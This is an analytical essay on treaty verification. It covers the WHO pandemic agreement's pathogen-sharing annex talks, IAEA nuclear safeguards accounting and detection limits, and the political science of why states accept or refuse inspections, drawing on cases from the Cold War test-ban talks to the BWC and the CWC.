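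Article 12 sets out an exchange in which governments quickly share samples and sequences of dangerous pathogens and, "on an equal footing", everyone shares the benefits. In a pandemic emergency, the highest level of alert, each "participating manufacturer" gives WHO access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease as it makes them (WHO, 2025). It must donate at least 10% of its production and reserves the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. A company making 500 million doses would donate at least 50 million and normally offer about 50 million more for sale. In a lesser international emergency, the annex need only include "options" for access.

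*Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), a series on the negotiations, describes the fixed share of production as a key request of developing countries. But Article 12 leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to the PABS annex, so the 20% share does not apply to any manufacturer until governments agree on the annex.

Countries also can't put the rest of the agreement into effect while they negotiate the annex. Under the Assembly's resolution, they may not sign until it has adopted the annex, a condition that a later *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) calls uncommon in international law. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications and takes effect 30 days after the 60th. All parts of the PABS system must start at the same time, so companies can't get the samples first and negotiate about vaccines later. This protects developing countries, but any unresolved part holds up everything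 else.

### Why the annex is late

The annex was due at the Assembly of May 2026, but on 22 May the Assembly gave negotiators another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). A special session could have adopted the annex as early as the end of 2026, but people close to the talks thought that unlikely. In November governments were still aiming for May 2027.

Much of the trouble comes from timing, because a country hands over samples in the first days of an outbreak, while vaccines appear months later, when it has nothing left to withhold. Developing countries therefore want companies to commit before receiving anything. Buder reports that more than 80 states proposed standard contracts in December 2025. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly every regional bloc asked for contracts when talks resumed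 the following September. In *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System*, Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026) make the legal argument that the annex can't oblige states to share while letting the users of their samples decide whether to take part.

The European Union and other rich vaccine producers accept binding contracts in principle but want obligations to depend on who is using the material and why. They fear that commitments at the earliest stage of research would slow it down, burden small companies and drive users to other sources. There are vaccine producers on both sides of this division, since China, India and Brazil all make vaccines and belong to the Group for Equity, which negotiates mainly for developing countries.

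*Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the rival designs that the two sides put forward in July 2026. Under the Africa Group's "federated" model, samples and data stay with the country or region that collected them. A company registers, signs a contract with WHO promising to donate 10% of its products and provide 10% at cost, and then sends its analysis to be run where the data are, so that only the results leave. Under the EU's "hybrid" model, existing laboratories and databases continue side by side, including some that anyone can use without registering. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network objects that users could then take sequences anonymously and owe nothing. The Europeans object that the federated model could slow research down, though the model's sponsors say that a similar European system for human genomes answers queries in 5 to 30 minutes.

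Governments also disagree about what they would have to share, and when. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that many developed countries want notice within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others want to assess the risk first, because their scientists may find such a microbe in remote wildlife where it does not yet threaten anyone. Some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause only a smaller emergency, without promising vaccines if that emergency occurred. One delegate from a developing country told Third World Network that accepting a duty to share on those terms would be impossible.

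### How much a sample is worth

In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026), who directs Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a group that works on access to medicines, thinks both designs rest on weak leverage. A pandemic virus spreads to many countries, so a company can soon get it elsewhere. PABS would not be exclusive, and Love says many countries have already agreed to share pathogens outside it. Companies also increasingly train AI models on millions of sequences, and it may be impossible to show that one country's data led to a particular vaccine. Meanwhile, conditions on access make it harder for scientists to combine data from many sources.

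KEI would have governments refuse to register or allow the sale of a pandemic product unless its maker has a contract with WHO. The maker would owe the 20% whether or not it had used a PABS sample. A company can avoid an obligation tied to samples by getting the virus from another source, but if European governments adopted KEI's rule, it could not sell there without a contract.

Cullinan reports that Pakistan's delegate answered the first part of this argument in November 2026: "Availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access". The objection has some merit, because companies want well-documented samples early to check tests and vaccines against the real virus, and for a rare disease only one or two countries may have them. Indonesia's refusal mattered for this reason. But the negotiators most want to prevent another pandemic like COVID-19, and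 the sequence of that virus was public within weeks of the first reported cases. A country that withheld its samples after that would have had little to bargain with.

Nuclear suppliers have more leverage than countries that share pathogen sequences, because reactors need regular refuelling and only a few countries sell the fuel. Once a country shares a sequence, anyone can copy it and the country can't take it back. Even so, nuclear exporters needed nearly two decades after India's 1974 test to stop undercutting one another, while the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system would have to stop sequences leaking from every country with an outbreak and a laboratory.

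A weakness of Love's plan is that it moves the leverage to governments with large markets, mostly the same ones that bought up the vaccines in 2021. He partly concedes this, saying that the opposition comes from countries that don't want to enforce the shares or don't expect others to. A government that turned away a vaccine in a pandemic because its maker had no WHO contract would be keeping it from its own voters, so the threat would be believable only if companies signed well beforehand. The United States, the largest market for medicines, has left WHO and would not be bound by the annex.

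## How fissile material is counted

Nobody can copy plutonium the way they can copy a gene sequence. A government that wants another kilogram has to make it in a plant, where inspectors can weigh it. To cheat, it has to either hide a shortage in its accounts or hide an entire plant.

Plutonium was just as easy to weigh in 1946, when the Baruch Plan failed, so having material that could be counted was not enough to produce an inspectorate, though it may have been necessary. Counting also works much better in some kinds of plant than in others.

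### Why a bomb's ingredients suit inspection

A chain reaction dies out if the lump of fissile material is too small. The minimum depends on physics and on the design of the bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Weapons that use only uranium usually need a few tens of kilograms.

Neither uranium nor plutonium occurs in nature in a form usable in a bomb. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the variety (or *isotope*) that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Plutonium occurs only in traces. A government has two ways to get enough of either.

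*Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Most modern plants turn uranium into a gas and spin it in thousands of centrifuges, which separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bomb designers prefer about 90%. The same machines can make both, so inspectors need to know how much uranium enters and leaves the plant and how enriched it is.

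Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium. A *reprocessing* plant recovers this plutonium by chopping up the used fuel, dissolving it in acid and separating the plutonium out. Inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies at the reactor, but at the reprocessing plant they have to measure the plutonium in a liquid.

Both methods require expensive equipment that few companies make. The products are also radioactive, and each isotope emits gamma rays at particular energies, so an inspector can often identify the contents of a can without opening it.

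Fissile material has few uses besides weapons. Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) fuels some research reactors and warships, and some power stations burn plutonium mixed with uranium. An unexplained stock therefore has few innocent explanations. One awkward exception is that a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a submarine, though it must tell the agency and agree on the terms.

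### How much is too much

The IAEA counts nuclear material in *significant quantities*. A significant quantity is the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. It allows for losses during manufacture, so it is larger than the amount in the finished weapon. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary also gives a *detection time* for each kind of material, the longest the agency wants to take to notice that a significant quantity is missing.

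| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts from it | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

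The conversion times assume that a government has already built and tested everything else. A government that had done so could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts well before the month ended.

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed these goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The same paper lists smaller amounts that critics think would be enough for a bomb. The 2022 glossary keeps the significant quantities but gives no fixed detection times. It describes inspection plans that the agency draws up for each country.

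### From declaration to conclusion

Safeguards begin with a *declaration*. A government that signs a comprehensive agreement sends the agency a list of all its nuclear material and the designs of its plants. It divides the plants into accounting areas, and for each area it reports every receipt and shipment within 30 days of the end of the month.

The second step is *measurement*. Plant operators weigh and analyse their material, and inspectors repeat some of the measurements by weighing containers, counting neutrons and gamma rays, and sending samples to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. Inspectors also compare one plant's shipping records with the receiving plant's records.

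Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they choose containers at random. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. To get 8 kg, a government would have to empty at least four. The glossary's formula for the number of cans to check is

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

where *N* is the number of cans, *D* the number a cheat would have to empty, and β the chance of missing all of them that the agency is prepared to accept. For a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can, β is 0.1 and the inspectors check 88 cans. If they settle for a 20% chance, 11 are enough. This assumes that their instruments always recognise an empty can.

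*Seals and cameras* cover the time between visits. An inspector who has measured a can puts a numbered seal on it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, there is less need to remeasure the can. Some seals electronically record each opening. Cameras monitor storage ponds and doorways, and radiation detectors can register material passing through a gate.

The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice before a routine inspection of a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, although it may make some visits unannounced. It sometimes inspects several plants at once so that a government can't move the same fuel from one to another and have it counted twice. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to points that the agency and the government have agreed on in advance.

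Finally, the agency draws a *conclusion* about each country every year. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Of these, 137 had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, and in 61 others it could conclude this only for the material they had declared.

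### The material balance

The central calculation is simple bookkeeping. For each accounting area, usually once a year, inspectors work out

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

MUF stands for *material unaccounted for*. A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 140 kg has a MUF of 10 kg.

Inspectors can count sealed cans in a store or fuel assemblies in a reactor, so the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material should be zero. Enrichment, reprocessing and fuel-making plants handle gas, liquid and powder, and there the difference is almost never zero, because scales and chemical tests have errors and some material sticks to the pipes. *Unsafeguardable Enriching Uranium and Reprocessing Spent Fuel* calls these plants the hardest for the IAEA to safeguard. If 10 kg of plutonium appears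 to be missing, the difference could be an ordinary error or the loss of enough material for a bomb.

Statistics can distinguish a real loss of material from measurement error only when the loss is large. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% in closing the material balance at a reprocessing plant, which is about 80 kg a year for a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium annually.

1. One per cent of 8,000 kg gives a standard error of 80 kg.
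2. The agency has to set an alarm level. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the level is 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg.
3. A government that took exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because the measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it.
4. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 × 80 kg higher, which makes about 263 kg.

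That is nearly 33 significant quantities. The smaller losses look like this:

| Plutonium taken in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

So if a government took enough for one bomb, the annual balance would be hardly more likely to raise an alarm than if it had taken nothing. To catch that loss with 95% probability, the plant would have to close its balance to within 0.03%, about 33 times more accurately. Lowering the false-alarm rate makes losses harder to detect. At the 1% rate that the 2022 glossary gives as typical, the detectable loss rises to about 318 kg.

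Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a similar estimate in 1990 for the reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* (Lyman, 2005) gives his result as 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. His result is a little lower because he assumed the plant would handle less plutonium, about 7,500 kg a year. The IAEA had once used the same formula to set itself a more realistic goal, but had apparently dropped that goal by 1991. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of reprocessing, suspects that the figures were embarrassing.

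Other specialists were more hopeful, as in J. E. Lovett's article *International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective* (American Physical Society, July 1990). The 1% figure dates from the 1970s, and a well-run modern plant may do better. But even with an error of 0.5%, the smallest detectable loss would be more than 130 kg.

### More frequent balances, and cameras

One remedy is to close the balance more often. The example plant handles about 160 kg a week, so a 1% error in a weekly balance is 1.6 kg, and inspectors could detect a loss of about 5 kg. Miller found that inspectors could use weekly balances to detect the sudden removal of 8 kg from a large plant.

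Cleaning out and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running, a method known as *near-real-time accountancy*. This method is less effective at catching slow theft. A government that took 8 kg over 50 weeks would remove 160 grams a week, a tenth of the error in the weekly estimate. If an instrument always reads slightly high, the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

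Cameras and seals help detect small thefts because they do not depend on the size of the measurement error. Someone has to take even a small amount out through a door, a wall or a pipe. If the accounts have a 6% chance of revealing the loss of 8 kg, and the cameras and gate monitors independently have an 80% chance, the combined chance is about 81%, nearly all of it from the cameras and monitors.

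The agency can calculate the figure for accounting, but nobody has a good way to measure that 80%. A camera failure or broken seal also does not prove that anyone took material. According to the glossary, inspectors settle such doubts by measuring the material again, which brings back the measurement error.

Lyman describes several real shortfalls, with no evidence of theft in any of them. At a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, powder clung to the equipment, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. Instruments could measure the powder inside the equipment only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open. After a campaign group made the dispute public, the operator agreed, spent $100 million on the work, and reported in late 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

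In 2003 Japan admitted that it had measured 206 kg less plutonium at the Tokai reprocessing plant than should have arrived there since 1977. A few months later it attributed all but 59 kg to waste, radioactive decay and pieces of fuel casing. Lyman doubts that anyone could know those amounts so precisely.

A feed pipe at the British reprocessing plant Thorp leaked about 190 kg of plutonium in solution inside the plant, and nobody noticed for eight months. The leak was an accidental test of the plant's material accounting, because near-real-time accountancy was supposed to be working there and nobody was trying to hide the loss. The first warning did come from the accounts, in March 2005, when the plant's safeguards staff saw that too little material was arriving.

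### Plants that nobody declared

A government can also build a secret plant and feed it uranium that it never reported, and every declared balance can still close. The IAEA distinguishes between the *correctness* of a declaration (whether the listed material is there) and its *completeness* (whether the list leaves anything out). Until 1991, the agency's routine work dealt almost entirely with correctness.

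Iraq exposed the gap, because the accounts for its declared reactor fuel balanced while it was trying to enrich other uranium, mainly with large electromagnets. The agency could already legally request a special inspection outside the declared plants, but it needed some reason to suspect a particular place.

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) judge that the most significant changes to safeguards came after 1991 and altered the International Atomic Energy Agency's whole approach to verification. The agency still checked governments' reports, but it also began to look for signs of activity they had not reported. The main additions were swipe samples, satellite images and wider access.

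*Swipe samples* collect the dust that nuclear work leaves behind. An inspector wipes a wall or a machine with a clean cotton cloth, and a laboratory tests it for uranium and plutonium. The Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis* explains that the particles can reveal past as well as current activities. The European Union's laboratory in Karlsruhe began this work in the 1990s.

The laboratories use two main methods. *Bulk analysis*, the more sensitive, dissolves the whole sample and gives an average. *Particle analysis* examines single grains about a thousandth of a millimetre across and can show how enriched the uranium is and how old the material is. If a plant has declared 5% enrichment, one grain at 60% needs an explanation. The IAEA has counted about 15,000 samples from more than 450 places in 84 countries.

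Such sensitive tests are easy to spoil. Inspectors work in pairs, and only one touches the cloth. They may swipe their own hands and clothes before going in, to show later that they did not bring in the dust. The IAEA removes the names of the country and the site before it sends samples to laboratories in member states. It also adds control samples to check the laboratories' work.

The agency can take swipes wherever its inspectors already have access. It also buys satellite images from commercial companies and studies trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments. An image may show a new building or road, but a small enrichment plant is hard to recognise from above because centrifuges fit in an ordinary-looking hall and use little electricity.

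*Wider access* comes with the Additional Protocol. A government that accepts it reports on its uranium mines, its nuclear research and the factories that make certain equipment. Inspectors may visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, but they are not allowed to check everything routinely.

Governments also agreed in principle to let inspectors take samples across wide areas, but the IAEA's board must approve the method first. Lyman notes that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee that inspectors would find every secret plant.

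### Cases found and missed

The IAEA usually relied on others to find hidden sites, but its inspectors were good at exposing false statements once they were there.

| State and year of discovery | What it had hidden | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Several enrichment projects | Inspections after the Gulf War, with help from a defector and foreign intelligence |
| North Korea, 1992 | Extra rounds of plutonium separation | The agency's own samples |
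| Romania, 1992 | A tiny plutonium experiment from 1985 | The new government told the agency |
| Iran, 2002 | An enrichment plant at Natanz and related work | An exiled opposition group announced it |
| Libya, 2003 | Centrifuges and weapon designs | Libya admitted it after secret talks with Britain and the United States |
| South Korea, 2004 | Small enrichment and plutonium experiments | The government reported them under its new Additional Protocol |
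| Egypt, 2004 | Unreported experiments with uranium | The agency followed up published papers |
| Syria, 2007 | A reactor in the eastern desert | Israel bombed it |

The agency's own work gave the first warning in only two of these eight cases, North Korea and Egypt. The South Korean case also counts in favour of the new system, since the Additional Protocol prompted the government to report. In the other five, the first warning came from outside information or followed a war or a change of government.

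Laboratory analysis can test a country's account of its plutonium production, as it did in North Korea. The government said that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. The isotope plutonium-241 decays into americium at a known rate, half of it in a little over 14 years, so chemists can estimate when a sample was last purified. The samples from North Korea had different ages, so the country must have separated plutonium more than once.

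In 2003, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took swipe samples at a workshop in Iran and found particles of highly enriched uranium, even though the government had renovated the rooms. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and the agency later judged that this explained most of them. Swipe samples can detect uranium particles but can't always show how they got there.

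Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases, because there may be programmes that nobody has found. The table also leaves out any governments that never started a programme for fear of inspectors.

Historians know of no state that built a bomb by slowly skimming plutonium from a plant under IAEA safeguards. All the governments in the table hid some of their work instead, which suggests that counting declared material closed off the easier way. But few governments have had the chance to skim from a very large plant. When Lyman wrote in 2005, Rokkasho was the only large commercial reprocessing plant with IAEA safeguards, and it was still in start-up tests. The team that designed its safeguards system said the most important factor in the system's success was open cooperation from the operator and the Japanese government, which inspectors could not expect from a government that wanted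 to cheat.

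## Inspection and the risk of exposing secrets

Inspectors looking for forbidden missiles at a base also see its guards, roads and other weapons, so even a government that keeps an agreement may have good reason to turn them away. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to limiting weapons by agreement.

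Two rivals could in principle agree to the outcome an arms race would produce and save the money they would have spent on it. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat. But a government could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect any place at any time, so its refusal to do so also needs an explanation.

### The model

The model has two states, a watcher and a rival that might secretly arm. In each period, the watcher can offer concessions, such as lifting sanctions, or resort to war or an arms race. The rival decides whether to spend money on arming, which may fail. If the attempt succeeds, everybody finds out, and the rival can demand more from then on. If it fails, the watcher may or may not notice. Under a deal, the watcher makes concessions as long as it does not catch the rival arming.

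Without inspectors, the watcher has to rely on its own spies and satellites. The deal then holds only if the chance that cheating comes to light, multiplied by what the deal is worth, outweighs the gain from arming in secret. In slightly simplified symbols, the condition is

*δ* × [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *δ* × *λ* × *G* − *k*

- *δ*, the discount factor, is the value today of one unit received next period;
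- *λ* is the chance that arming succeeds in a given period;
- *τ* is the chance that the watcher notices an attempt that has not succeeded;
- *S* is the deal surplus, which is what the two states together save by avoiding war or an arms race;
- *G* is how much better off the rival would be with the weapon than after punishment for cheating;
- *k* is the cost of trying for one period.

Suppose that *δ* is 0.95, *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 0.02, *S* is 1 and *G* is 3.

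1. The right side is 0.95 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.02, or 0.265.
2. The left side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9*τ*), or 0.095 + 0.855*τ*.
3. The deal holds if *τ* is at least 0.17 / 0.855, which is about 0.20.

The watcher therefore needs only a 20% chance per period of noticing an attempt. A rival that kept trying until it either got the weapon or was caught would succeed about 36% of the time. Cheating still would not be worthwhile, because a 36% chance of gaining 3 is worth hardly more than the surplus of 1 it would risk, and arming takes money and time.

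The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as changing one number at a time shows:

| Change to the example | Detection chance needed per period |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The weapon is worth twice as much (*G* = 6) | 53% |
| Arming succeeds twice as often (*λ* = 0.2) | 47% |
| The deal is worth twice as much (*S* = 2) | 4% |
| The weapon is worth much less (*G* = 1.2) | 0% |

If spies and satellites can't provide the required level of monitoring, inspectors can provide the rest. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the rival was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, no matter how tempting the weapon.

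But inspections may also improve the watcher's prospects in a war. In the example, everything the two states dispute is worth 20 over time, because 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. Suppose they would fight without a deal, and the war would leave the watcher with 17, leave the rival with 2, and destroy the remaining 1. Under a deal, the rival could always expel the inspectors and try to arm, which would be worth about 2.3 to it. The deal must therefore give the rival at least 2.3, which leaves at most 17.7 for the watcher. If the inspectors' discoveries raised the watcher's value of attacking from 17 to 18, it would rather attack than keep the deal. The rival would foresee this and keep the inspectors out.

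Inspections have to be thorough enough to reveal cheating but not so thorough that they invite an attack, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements. When Coe and Vaynman extend their model so that both states can arm, they find that there is no deal if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although Saddam Hussein planned to revive them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors after that. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to the other secrets inspectors would have seen. The United States was trying to help Saddam's domestic enemies overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons work also ran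 Saddam's personal security, so questioning its staff could have revealed how to kill him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss this danger. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

The evidence for Iraq's motive is good, but Coe and Vaynman's further claim that the 2003 war would have been avoided without the trade-off is doubtful. Inspectors returned in November 2002, made hundreds of visits, including some to Saddam's palaces, and found no stockpiles. The United States invaded the following March anyway.

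Between the world wars, governments limited warships but not armies or air forces. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 had no inspectors and did not need them, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. Limits on aircraft were harder to check, because a factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused them, wanting to hide its weakness from France as much as from an enemy. The head of the British navy's ministry spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers worried that if France saw how few weapons Britain had, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Germany's demand for equal rights to arm was another obstacle to general disarmament, and Germany walked out of the talks in October 1933.

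Coe and Vaynman compare two Cold War attempts to limit the same kind of weapon. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to escape satellites. Soviet officials objected that the inspectors would be spies. American officials then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. In a second round of talks, from 1985, negotiators settled on much narrower access. At one production plant, inspectors would use a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals were mainly protecting themselves from embarrassment. The two governments signed the treaty in December 1987.

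Coe and Vaynman chose cases from different periods and with different types of weapons, which strengthens their argument. They calculate that these arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the spending at stake, not how much of it better inspections would have saved.

### Twenty-four military technologies

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why some technologies are easier to inspect than others. It covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, and rates each on two dimensions. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people make and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it between the two. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspecting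 a widely used technology is likely to expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

A few technologies changed over time, so the 24 technologies give 29 cases in four groups.

| Military and civilian uses | Breadth of use | Cases | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970; early satellites | Agreements, with varied kinds of checking |
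| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with no inspectors or with limits on where and when they could go |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology; early firearms | Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | One agreement, the BWC |

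Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". Their main example is the attempt to ban anti-satellite weapons, which failed in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban, and the Americans could not find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal sensitive information.

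The study also disagrees with Coe and Vaynman about long-range missiles. Talks on freezing their numbers failed in 1964, and the first limits came in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets, because the Soviet Union began putting them in underground silos while still launching spacecraft from large open pads. They cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that described the missile and space programmes as clearly separate. Both changes happened within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

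Nuclear technology escapes the dead zone because it is isolated from other military technology. The same plant can serve a power station or a bomb, which by itself should make nuclear technology nearly as hard to control as space weapons, but a visitor to a power station learns almost nothing about the country's tanks, ships or air defences. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet members of the IAEA's staff would steal industrial secrets, but they did not raise any wider military danger. They also thought inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving the Soviets less reason to attack.

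The choice of what to inspect mattered as much as the technology. Inspectors check the few large plants that produce fissile material. A ban on turning that material into bombs would have required visits to many military bases, because the work is small in scale and resembles ordinary explosives testing. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme similarly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no routine monitoring of military sites. The five states with the most sensitive nuclear secrets were exempt anyway.

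The study has only five cases in the dead zone, too few for a count to settle much, and governments have had little reason to ban one of them, motor vehicles, anyway. The theory needs to be tested on particular negotiations.

### Three inspections a year or seven

In the talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the trade-off between inspection and secrecy became a dispute over the number of on-site visits. Instruments abroad could detect a large underground explosion, but could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake. The United States wanted the right to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors, and at first asked for about 20 visits a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960, withdrew the offer in 1961, and returned to two or three in December 1962, shortly after the Cuban missile crisis. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven. Nikita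 Khrushchev, who believed that American officials had privately said three would be enough, complained that he had been made to look foolish in front of his ministers.

Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union had 50 unexplained tremors in a year and five of them were secret tests. Three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. In practice, inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, so both figures are probably too low.

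Soviet officials openly called inspection a cover for espionage, and in 1960 they were hiding the fact that they had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans feared. American satellites had exposed this weakness by late 1961, but Khrushchev still never offered more than three inspections a year, which suggests that secrecy was not his only reason. The American number reflected politics as well as technical judgment, because President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators thought even seven was too few.

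The outcome fits the model better than the bargaining does, because the partial ban of 1963 covered only explosions that each government could detect with its own instruments. But military leaders in both countries also wanted to keep testing underground, which made a complete ban unattractive regardless of what inspectors might see.

### A ban without inspectors

The BWC is the only agreement to come out of the dead zone, and the model may explain why governments could sign it without any verification. In the worked example, a deal needs no detection if the weapon is worth 1.2 or less to the state that gets it. Around 1970, many Western officials thought biological weapons were worth very little because they acted slowly and could infect the attacker's own troops. President Nixon gave up the American programme in November 1969, before there was a treaty. Soviet leaders evidently valued the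 weapons more highly, since they expanded their programme after signing.

Vaynman and Volpe treat the convention's lack of verification as support for their theory. That is partly reasonable, but they had predicted that severe constraints would "doom" agreements of this kind, and nearly every state has joined this one. A treaty without inspectors may also do some good. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, gives the convention a major share of the credit for keeping biological weapons from spreading widely.

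From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to add inspections. States would declare their most relevant laboratories, accept some randomly chosen visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the draft, saying that the measures would not catch cheaters and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. This is almost exactly the trade-off in the model, because the United States found the inspections both too weak to reassure it and too intrusive to accept.

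The United States also had something to hide. Two months later, the New York Times revealed that American agencies had been secretly building a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small germ-production plant, which officials described as defensive research. American drug companies had also lobbied against random visits. But the new Bush administration disliked several other treaties too, so the protocol might have failed in Washington even with milder inspections.

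For the next two decades, governments could not agree to negotiate on verification again. One reason is that the convention bans any germ or toxin held in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. This definition keeps the ban up to date as science changes, but it requires an inspector to judge what a laboratory intends, since a vaccine maker may have a good reason to grow anthrax.

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification on its agenda. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a dispute in February 2026 over how much of the convention verification should cover. The United States wanted to limit it to the articles that ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Others wanted it to cover the rest of the convention too, and some of them especially wanted to include the promise of scientific cooperation with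 poorer countries. The delegates agreed that the 2027 review conference should create another group to study verification.

By the end of August, according to CBW Events, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, including nearly all of the passage on what the next group might discuss about verification. The remaining disputes include sanctions, export controls and how far the new bodies should need unanimity. The working group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. Its last session is due on 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Agreement would lead only to further talks about whether to have inspectors.

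### Why chemical plants opened their gates

The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, provides for routine inspections of civilian plants. These plants' recipes and production methods may be very valuable to competitors, and according to Vaynman and Volpe, companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect them.

The limits are specific. Companies can cover equipment and put away papers unrelated to the visit. Inspectors can set their instruments to compare a sample only with a library of relevant chemicals, so the sample's other contents stay secret. Even a state accused of cheating can wait up to 108 hours before letting inspectors into the site.

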